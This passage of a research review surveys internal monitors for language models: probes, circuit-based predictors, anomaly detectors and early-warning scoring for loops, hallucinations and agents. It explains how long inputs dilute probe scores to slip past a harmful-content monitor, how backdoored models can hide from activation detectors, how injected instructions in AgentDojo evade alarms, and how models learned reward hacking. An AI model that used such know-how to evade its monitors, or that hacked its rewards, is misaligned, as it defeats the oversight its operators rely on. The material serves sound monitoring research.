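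Fixed and retrained probes also gave different results on negation. In one case, the fixed probe gave a probability of 0.000 to the correct answer, which was that the drug bromocriptine was unlikely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms. The probe had probably learned to treat "not" as a sign of a wrong answer. Since the retrained probes in the True-False experiment worked well on negated statements, the error may come from the probe rather than the model's activations.

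Even where a probe still ranked examples well, an alarm threshold often stopped working. For Llama 3 8B, the best cut-off was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for internet slang. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe's accuracy fell from 74% on textbook questions to about 60% on clinical notes. The clusters in the activations seem to have moved as well as blurred, as in the last row of the earlier invented example.

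### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks, whereas other probes warn of failures in the model's own output, such as repetition loops. To fix the failure on long prompts, Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores, because training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

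Averaging a probe's token scores can hide a harmful passage in a long input. Suppose the probe gives each token of a harmful passage a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above 0. With 100 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones, the average is 2. With 100 harmful tokens and 9,900 harmless ones, it is −0.94, so the probe misses the attack even though it scored every token correctly.

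One of the new designs uses the highest score in the prompt instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could get a false high score. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one, the probe would flag a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens 1% of the time and one of 100,000 tokens 63% of the time. Another design averages scores over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum, which should make it less sensitive to a single stray score.

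The new designs improved results on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues found that the probes also needed varied training data to perform well across many kinds of input. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult, and the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

These results measure the monitor's accuracy, not Gemini's accuracy on users' tasks. The closest behavioural comparison is with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. The best probes had error rates similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and Gemini 2.5 Flash's otherwise. Using Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower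 error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

This arrangement works only if the probe's scores are uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A shift can instead push the scores to an extreme, as in some of the medical tests, where nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The system would then rely on the probe for prompts that should go to the larger model. An operator could guard against this by also sending the larger model a random sample of the prompts with extreme scores and tracking how often the two disagree.

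## Do changes in internal mechanisms predict failure on unfamiliar inputs?

A circuit, unlike a probe, identifies parts of the network that help produce the answer. If a model solves familiar problems with certain parts but doesn't use them on an unfamiliar problem, its answer may be less trustworthy.

### The same sums in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this idea on 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 additions and subtractions written in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", and the same problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. The correct answers stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

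To find the units that produce the answers, the researchers used attribution patching, which is a fast approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and copies one unit's activation from the first run into the second. If the model then leans towards 66 instead of 22, the unit matters. Testing every unit this way takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

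attribution of unit i = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)) × ∂M/∂aᵢ.

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the same prompt with its signs flipped, and aᵢ is the unit's activation. M measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to x over its answer to x′, scaled to equal 1 on x and 0 on x′. The gradient comes from the run on x′. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the addition prompt x and 1 on the subtraction prompt x′, and M rises by 0.1 when the activation rises by 1. The attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.2, so copying the activation from the run on x into the run on x′ should restore about a fifth of the preference for 66.

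M uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the method needs no labels and still works in a format where the model is usually wrong.

For each model, de Varda and colleagues defined the digit circuit as the 1% of units with the highest average attribution on sums written in digits. They then calculated a loading for each sum written in words, which is the total attribution of the digit circuit's units on that sum. The models almost always got sums with a low loading wrong. They were more likely to get sums with a high loading right, but still failed on many of them. Using the digit circuit therefore seems close to necessary for a right answer, but not sufficient.

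The correlation between loading and correctness was positive and statistically significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation in English was 0.38. The median model gets 93% of the Italian sums wrong, so predicting failure on every Italian sum, without looking at loading, would be right 93% of the time for that model.

The circuits for different formats shared fairly few units. On average, about a quarter of the units in the English circuit were also in the digit circuit, compared with about one in seven for Spanish and one in eight for Italian. Two random sets of this size would share about one unit in a hundred. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and a non-significant 0.47 in Italian.

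Attribution patching is an approximation, so the study also copied the digit circuit's actual activations from one run to the other. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was more often correct on sums where this copying restored more of the preference. The relationship was much weaker for copies of random units.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares how much of the variation in correctness was accounted for by the loading and by the entropy of the model's output at the end of the prompt.

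| Format | Digit-circuit loading | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy explained slightly more than the loading in English and far more in Spanish, and it takes much less compute. The loading still added some information in all three languages. It also predicted whether the model would be right at least as well as two probes trained to do so on 2,000 sums written in digits.

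The loading predicts correctness only if the reference circuit comes from problems the model can solve. When de Varda and colleagues built Llama's digit circuit from sums it had got right, the loading's correlation with correctness in words was 0.30 to 0.38. When they built the circuit from sums it had got wrong, the correlation was between −0.05 and 0.11. The reference circuit does not have to come from digits. With samples in which 80% of the answers were right, a circuit from any of the four formats predicted correctness in the other three.

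### Checking whether the model still carries out a known computation

A high loading shows that the model used the same units, but not that those units had the same function. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start from a description of the algorithm that a model uses and test whether the model still carries out the steps. In one of their tasks, PriceTag, the model must judge whether an item's price falls within a range. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

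Researchers use interchange interventions to find where the model stores the result of each check. They run the model on two questions, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose the first question asks whether an $8 item costs between $5 and $10, and the model answers yes. The second question asks the same about a $12 item. If the activations copied from the second run hold the result of the upper-limit check, the answer to the first question should change to no. The researchers search for the part of the activations where the answer after copying most often matches the algorithm's prediction, using questions that the model originally answers correctly.

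Counterfactual simulation applies the same intervention to a new question. It copies the new question's activations into k questions that the model has already answered correctly and calculates

score = (number of answers that match the algorithm's prediction)/k.

If the model answers "no" for a $12 item, but copying its activations from that run into other runs doesn't change their answers to "no", it probably didn't reach its answer through the usual check. The method treats such an answer as more likely to be wrong.

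Value probing requires fewer resources. It trains a linear classifier to identify the result of a check from the activations that store it, and uses the classifier's confidence on a new question as the score. The score is low if the activations lie between the usual patterns for "above" and "below". Value probing doesn't need examples of wrong answers, unlike a probe trained to recognise mistakes.

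Huang and colleagues tested both methods mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with PriceTag and four other tasks:

- IOI: name the person who appears only once in a short story
- RAVEL: name the country a city is in
- MMLU: answer multiple-choice exam questions
- UnlearnHP: obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

The table shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, first on familiar prompts and then after one change to each task. The confidence column uses the best of four confidence scores on each test set. The ordinary probe uses the last token of the prompt and is trained on both right and wrong answers.

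| Task and change | Task accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| RAVEL, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
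| MMLU, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.77 → 0.85 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes tested, including the first four in the table. On longer Harry Potter passages, confidence did better. The ordinary probe was the best method on familiar PriceTag questions, but a new currency sign removed most of its advantage over guessing. Value probing was less consistent, and it did much worse than confidence on IOI and RAVEL.

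Counterfactual simulation works best when researchers know the mechanism well. For MMLU, they know only how the model selects an option by its position, not how it works out the law or algebra behind the answer, and the method had only a small advantage over confidence. But when researchers know the whole algorithm, they may have little need for a prediction, because they can check the answer directly. For example, a two-line program can check whether a price is within a range. The method is more useful for a task like RAVEL, where researchers can locate the country in the activations without knowing whether it's the right country.

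A missing step doesn't always mean something has gone wrong, either. In PriceTag, when the price fails the lower check, the model appears to answer no without making the upper one.

Another experiment on RAVEL comes closer to measuring a decline. Each prompt gave two examples of cities from one country, then asked about a city in a different country. Accuracy depended on the country used in the examples. The table shows results for five of the seven countries, along with the confidence score that did best throughout.

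| Country in the examples | Vietnam | India | Zimbabwe | Panama | Suriname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 89% | 85% | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| AUROC, confidence | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, counterfactual simulation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Confidence predicted failure about as well as counterfactual simulation while the model was still fairly accurate, then got much worse. Counterfactual simulation held steady as accuracy fell by 17 points, so in this case the internal monitor kept working as the behaviour it monitored degraded. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain because the main results table gives an accuracy of 78% for what seems to be the Suriname condition.

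### Predicting how a model will generalise before the shift

Some internal signals can be measured without unfamiliar inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, and "(()((" satisfies neither.

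All the models classified familiar strings almost perfectly. Their accuracy under the nesting rule ranged from 0% to 100% on unfamiliar strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order.

Li and colleagues tried to use a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. They looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head classified most of the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head. The researchers also studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Of those with a similar attention pattern, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and the pattern was present in 85% of all the models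 that followed it.

However, some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule did not help to implement it. Forcing all the heads in a bracket model to spread their attention evenly made models with one type of head worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, as expected. Models with another type got better, so that type's attention pattern had been suppressing the rule it predicted. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive pattern made almost no difference.

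This complicates the finding by Huang and colleagues that the best predictors are the parts of a model that affect its answers. But Huang and colleagues compared inputs to one model, while Li and colleagues compared many models with similar training. Across a set of similar models, a pattern can indicate which rule a model has learned, even if the pattern is only a side effect of learning that rule. A developer with one large model has no such set to compare, so they can't learn this way which patterns go with which rules.

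Tests on familiar data also revealed little about what the heads did on unfamiliar data. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of 0.6%, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

The attention pattern used for this kind of prediction is already present on familiar strings, where the model makes almost no mistakes. It could help a developer choose between models, but the prediction doesn't depend on the pattern changing before the model fails.

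### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, also rank models in advance, by comparing their circuits on several kinds of training data. The idea is that a classifier that generalises well should recognise dogs with much the same circuit in photographs and in cartoons, and should use a different circuit for horses. For two domains and c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

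CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − [1/(c(c − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in the first domain and the circuit for class j in the second. Suppose the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 and the two horse circuits 0.7, while the dog-horse pairs have similarities of 0.2 and 0.3. The score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. It falls if the circuits for the same class drift apart or if the circuits for different classes become more alike.

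The researchers calculated the score for 48 image classifiers spanning four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained each model on three of these domains and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy on the unseen domain and each of two predictors.

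| Dataset | CAS | Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Office-Home | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| DomainNet | 0.79 | 0.62 |

CAS therefore improves on a simple measure that developers already have. Another circuit-based method did better on PACS (a correlation of 0.98 for vision transformers, compared with 0.91 for CAS), but it requires data from outside the training domains.

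CAS needs data as well as weights, although the question in the abstract is whether generalisation can be predicted "from a trained model's weights alone". It uses labelled images from the training domains to find the circuits, then compares those domains two at a time. It also requires training small extra modules inside each network. It uses no images from the unseen domain, labelled or not.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a guarantee about ranking. If m is the average gap in CAS between two models, σ is how much the gap varies from one domain to another, and M is the number of domains sampled, the chance of putting the two models in the wrong order is at most

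σ²/(M × m²).

With σ half as large as m and three domains, this is 1/12, or about 8%. But the models here are ordered by true average CAS, not by accuracy. To connect the two orders, the researchers assume monotonicity, meaning that whenever one model is more accurate than another across domains, it also has a higher average CAS. They prove a related result only for models with perfect accuracy, and acknowledge that in their experiments the assumption holds "approximately rather than exactly".

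If the scores and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.88 means that about 15% of pairs are in the wrong order. Sampling more domains would not correct errors that occur because the relationship between score and accuracy is not monotonic. The guarantee also assumes that the domains are random draws from a fixed population, so it gives little assurance about a new kind of image that nobody thought to include.

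Another experiment gradually shifted the style of generated pictures from painting to photograph. CAS fell steadily as the style changed. But the researchers trained new models for each mixture of styles, so the result doesn't show whether one fixed model's circuits change before its accuracy does.

A circuit may also appear to change because of the method used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Circuits* that adding or removing a few examples can produce a substantially different circuit, even if the new examples show the same concept. For Office-Home, Banerjee and colleagues estimate that this kind of noise accounts for 0.118 of an average difference of 0.540 between domains, so most of the difference seems real.

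Anani and colleagues make circuits more stable by running the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components on which nearly all the runs agree. If each run drops every example with probability p, and τ is the required level of agreement, then a component's place in the circuit is guaranteed to survive

r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down,

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. This covers a handful of edits to the examples and not a new domain, but it would help researchers to tell a real change in the model's processing from an accident of sampling. The stable circuits were also up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on shifted images.

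### Flagging unusual processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally, and flags outputs that seem to come from different internal processing. It doesn't explain the difference or require anyone to know the circuit or the algorithm.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on prompts that each contained a name. The models were meant to answer correctly if the name came from Alice's group and follow a faulty rule if it came from Bob's. Anomaly detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to separate the two groups on harder questions with new names.

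Many detectors measured how far a question's activations were from the average for trusted questions, allowing for normal variation. Others used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head affected the choice between yes and no. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors on five of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
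| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some of Llama's poor results arose because it never learned the faulty rule for hemispheres, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. But it did learn the faulty rules for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than guessing. In the population task, the answers for Alice-type names also changed from all yes on easy questions to all no on hard ones, which may have made ordinary questions look anomalous.

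These detectors respond to how the model reached an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck. On Mistral, the basic distance detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.79 where they disagree, so it flagged the faulty rule at least as well when the rule gave the right answer. Flags on correct answers could help someone investigating the model's reasoning, but they would be false alarms to an operator trying to catch errors.

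Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations, because an attacker can train a model to disguise them. Instead, they make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights, w, and test whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the loss on trusted examples. In its basic form, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)],

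where ŷ is the original model's prediction for x, so the method doesn't need the correct answer. An ordinary photograph of a plane depends on many of the same weights as the trusted photographs of planes, so the losses tend to move together. Suppose an attacker has trained the model to answer "plane" whenever it sees a checkerboard patch. A picture with that patch depends on different weights, and its correlation with the trusted examples is lower.

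The method had an average defence rating of 0.93 on backdoors like this in image classifiers, across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98 on language models with backdoors, and it still worked on models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that read activations.

These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but they don't show that the method would predict ordinary failures under distribution shift. A backdoor is a separate mechanism that an attacker adds on purpose. A model can also fail while using its normal mechanism, as in the earlier crop example, and a search for unusual mechanisms would miss such failures. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on out-of-distribution inputs as preliminary.

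### When would the signal arrive?

Several of these scores can be computed only after the model has answered, so an operator could use them to withhold an answer but not to predict an error before the model makes it. The digit-circuit loading needs the model's finished answers to both the original sum and the version with its signs flipped, while output entropy is available at the end of the prompt. Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer, and then requires running the model again for each solved question. Functional attribution starts from the model's prediction.

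Value probing and detectors that measure the distance between activations can work on the prompt alone. They could produce a score before the answer begins, although they were less reliable in these experiments. CAS and the attention patterns are available before deployment. They help predict which model will generalise better, but not when a particular model will start to fail.

None of these experiments follows one fixed model through a gradually increasing shift to see whether its circuits or its accuracy changes first. The RAVEL experiment covers several levels of accuracy, but it measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones at each level, not when the mechanism starts to change. The arithmetic experiment compares only two conditions, problems written in digits and problems written as complete sentences in words.

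The same sums could provide a better test. Researchers could change "44 + 22" to "44 + twenty-two", then to "forty-four + twenty-two", and finally to "forty-four plus twenty-two", recording at each step the loading on the digit circuit, the output entropy and the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer. If the loading fell while the other two held steady, the mechanism would have changed before the output measures did.

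## Can internal monitors warn before a failure starts?

Many language model failures start partway through a response. A model may write 800 sensible tokens and then repeat one sentence until it reaches its length limit. A monitor that reads the model's activations at every token might raise an alarm before the repetition starts, in time for an operator to stop the response or generate another. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) introduces a protocol that separates these early warnings from alarms raised after the failure starts.

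### Scoring alarms against the onset

The protocol, called PREWARN, needs a set of responses in which someone has marked the onset of each failure. It has three steps:

1. On validation data, find the lowest alarm threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy responses raise an alarm. This share is the false-alarm budget.
2. Keep that threshold fixed and run the monitor on the test responses.
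3. Compare the position of each response's first alarm with the onset.

If a loop begins at token 900, a first alarm at token 750 has a lead of 750 − 900 = −150 and counts as an early warning. A first alarm at token 1,000 has a lead of +100 and counts only as a detection. A single token above the threshold raises an alarm, and the budget applies to the whole response, not to each token.

De Negri and colleagues applied the protocol to repetition loops in Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. A response counted as a loop only if it kept repeating itself until it reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the loops and quoted the text where each one began. Human reviewers checked every test response that had reached the limit. The reviewers kept the quoted onset in 74% to 92% of the loops,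 depending on the model.

The onset is the first token of the first cycle, before anything has been repeated. This is a strict convention for measuring warnings, because some alarms that count as detections would count as warnings if the onset were the first repeated token.

### A near-perfect AUROC without any warning

One monitor in the study raises an alarm only when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit, without using the text or the activations. Every loop reaches the limit and hardly any healthy response does, so this rule has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. But it can never warn before a loop starts, and on Apertus its median alarm comes 3,276 tokens after the onset.

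AUROC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes before a failure starts, because it is calculated from each response's highest token score, wherever that token is. To show this, De Negri and colleagues altered the scores of real probes in two ways, neither of which would produce a usable monitor. They either erased every score in a response except the highest, or shuffled the scores among the response's tokens. Neither change affects the highest score, so the AUROC stays the same. But the first alarm came before the onset in 1% to 2% of the flagged loops when only the highest score was left, and in 95% to 96% when the scores were shuffled.

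AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing a probe. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes for Apertus by AUROC on validation data, then by how many of the 256 tokens before each onset the probes flagged on test data. The rank correlation was only 0.33. When they ranked the probes by the share of flagged tokens on both datasets, the correlation was 0.94.

A widely used model for predicting sepsis had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the model's AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

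### Which monitors warned of loops?

The main monitors are linear probes that De Negri and colleagues trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a failure begins. A frozen probe uses the model's own activations, so it adds almost no computation. An adapted probe uses activations from a copy of the model with its lower layers adjusted to make the warning signs easier to detect, which requires running part of the model a second time.

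The table shows the share of each monitor's flagged loops for which the first alarm came before the onset, with the false-alarm rate capped at 5%. The repetition rule measures how many recent tokens repeat ones that appeared shortly before. The entropy rule raises an alarm when the model's next-token entropy has been unusually low for a few hundred tokens.

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
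|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Repetition rule | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Entropy rule | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |

On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probe raised an alarm before most loops began, with median leads of 172 and 137 tokens respectively. On Mistral, its median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began. The entropy rule did worse than random alarms on all three models, because a model's entropy becomes unusually low only once it is repeating itself.

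The table understates the probes' advantage over random alarms because the random alarms flagged only about a third of the loops. Of all the loops on Apertus, the frozen probe warned of 66%, while random alarms warned of about 8%.

Part of that advantage may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a typical healthy response would have ended, so a probe could give some warning just by tracking length. The probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses the longer those responses ran. The study's only length rule triggers only at the 4,096-token limit. A useful extra baseline would be an alarm that goes off at a fixed length, chosen on validation data to meet the same 5% budget.

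Mistral's loops leave less time for a warning because they start earlier. The median loop starts at about token 410, compared with 820 on Apertus and 1,140 on Llama. The frozen probe also gave no warning of loops on Mistral. It flagged 3% of the last 256 tokens before the onset, compared with 5% of earlier tokens.

### Warnings on new kinds of prompt

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources of prompts, competitive programming and medical reasoning, out of training and validation. The table compares the frozen probe's results on familiar and new sources, using the same thresholds.

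| Frozen probe | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops flagged, familiar sources | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Loops flagged, new sources | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| First alarm before onset, familiar sources | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| First alarm before onset, new sources | 46% | 20% | 12% |
| Random alarms before onset, new sources | 22% | 14% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate, familiar sources | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
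| False-alarm rate, new sources | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The probe still detected almost every loop, but it lost much of its ability to warn of loops before they started. On Mistral, its warnings did worse than random alarms. An operator who tracked only the share of loops flagged would not have noticed this decline.

Part of the explanation may be that the fixed threshold was in effect much stricter on the new prompts, where the false-alarm rate fell from about 5% to 0.3%. A stricter threshold delays alarms even on familiar prompts. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on those prompts, the first alarm preceded the onset in only 43% of the flagged loops on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral. The rates on the new prompts were slightly higher. The activations may therefore still have contained the warning signs, but with scores too low to reach the threshold. Llama's loops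 also started much sooner on the new prompts, at a median of about token 330.

Resetting the threshold using healthy responses to the new prompts would test this explanation. For loops, an operator could do this without labelling responses by hand, because any response that ends before the limit counts as healthy.

The adapted probes kept more of their ability to warn of loops on the new sources, but the results varied. On Apertus, one adapted probe warned of all 24 loops. On Llama, the probes warned of 53% of loops on average, with 95% for programming loops and 2% for medical ones. On Mistral, the average was 73%, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across three training runs.

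### What could an operator do with the alarms?

The Apertus test set from familiar sources has about 3,650 responses, of which 116 are loops. The frozen probe flagged all 116 loops, about 76 of them before the onset. Its measured false-alarm rate was 5.6%, or about 198 false alarms, compared with about 177 at a rate of exactly 5%. The table shows the same calculation for three budgets. The last column is the share of alarms that were followed by a loop, excluding alarms raised after a loop had begun.

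| Budget | False alarms | Loops flagged | Flagged before onset | Alarms followed by a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 114 | 49 | 50% |
| 5% | 198 | 116 | 76 | 28% |
| 10% | 378 | 116 | 87 | 19% |

At a budget of 5%, when an operator gets an alarm but sees nothing wrong with the text, the response is therefore healthy about 72% of the time. Such an alarm is good enough to justify a minor step, such as discarding the response and generating another, but not blocking the user or calling in a person each time.

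For loops, though, a warning is only slightly more useful than prompt detection. On Apertus, the repetition rule's median alarm came 230 tokens after the onset, about 400 tokens later than the frozen probe's. A typical loop runs for about 3,300 tokens, so stopping at the repetition rule's alarm would avoid most of the wasted computation. A warning would be much more useful for a failure that does its damage in the first few tokens, such as a command that deletes files.

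Rarer failures make the alarms harder to use. On the new prompts, Apertus produced only 24 loops in about 12,000 responses. With the original threshold, the frozen probe raised about 36 false alarms and gave 11 early warnings. Restoring the 5% false-alarm rate to get earlier alarms would produce about 600 false alarms for at most 24 warnings.

### Thresholds that fail in the other direction

On new prompts, the loop probes raised fewer false alarms than intended. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found more than intended in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an AI agent gets from its tools. Gao's probes read the agent's activations just after it receives the hidden instructions and predict whether it will carry them out, so any correct alarm comes before the harmful action.

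Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any of the safe attempts triggered an alarm. The probe with the highest AUROC (0.92) caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when the false-alarm budget was 5%, and 4 when it was 10%. Another probe (AUROC 0.80) caught 20 at the 10% budget, but its false-alarm rate was actually 18.7%. A monitor that used only the visible text and tool information caught 22, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, so reading the activations had no clear advantage.

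If the validation and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a false-alarm rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. Only the users' tasks differed between the two sets, while the agent and the type of attack stayed the same. So even after a modest shift, an operator can't assume that a fixed threshold will produce fewer false alarms rather than more.

Repeated checks, like longer prompts, give a probe more chances of a false alarm, which makes the false-alarm budget harder to meet. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per independent check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% in ten checks and 64% in twenty. A monitor that checked an agent at each of twenty steps would therefore interrupt most healthy runs.

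A strict budget also needs enough safe examples. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m safe cases. If 5% of all safe cases score above that threshold, the chance that none of the m did is 0.95ᵐ. This chance first falls below 5% at m = 59, so an operator needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95% confident of meeting a 5% budget. Another of Gao's tests, with an agent that used business software through a web browser, had only 23 safe cases. Gao's procedure set no threshold in that test, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

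Activations did help with the simpler task of predicting, before Llama 3.2 3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. At a 5% budget, a probe caught 72% of the refusals and a monitor based on the text of the request caught 61%.

### Hallucinations and agents

False claims can be harder to recognise than loops, even after they begin, because they can look like the text around them. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators marked unsupported claims token by token. The detectors used features of the text and the model's output probabilities, not its activations. The fastest detectors caught fewer than a third of the responses containing such claims, and in those they raised the alarm an average of 11 to 13 tokens after the onset. Marked claims average about 11 tokens, so a typical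 alarm comes at about the time the claim ends.

These results also depend on tolerating frequent false alarms. Itkin allowed an average of one per 100 tokens of accurate text, and a typical response is about 120 tokens long, so an accurate response would raise about one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to 1% of responses would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

Itkin also calculated a lower limit on the average delay:

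delay ≥ ln(γ)/D.

Here γ is the average number of tokens between false alarms, and D measures how strongly each token's features after the onset differ from those before it. With γ = 100 and D = 3.5, the limit is about 1.3 tokens. The formula assumes that the features change only at the onset, so it limits detection after the onset but doesn't rule out an earlier warning. Such a warning would require something to change while the text is still accurate. Itkin gave no credit for alarms before the onset, so the study can't show whether any of them were real warnings.

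*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), which also used RAGTruth, found that the first token of a false claim is much easier to detect than the later ones. This could help a monitor stop a false claim at its first token, but the monitor would still detect the failure only once it had started.

In other cases, it isn't clear when the failure starts. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports on models that learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The activations associated with hacking often rose early in the written reasoning, well before the final answer. An alarm at that point would leave time to withhold the answer, but the model may already have settled on the hack.

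The same problem affects monitors for agents. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on records of agents' actions and the feedback they received, without using activations. With a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, it caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. On a measure of how long before the end of a run the first alarm came, it scored 0.15 to 0.39, while four simpler methods scored 0.03 to 0.12.

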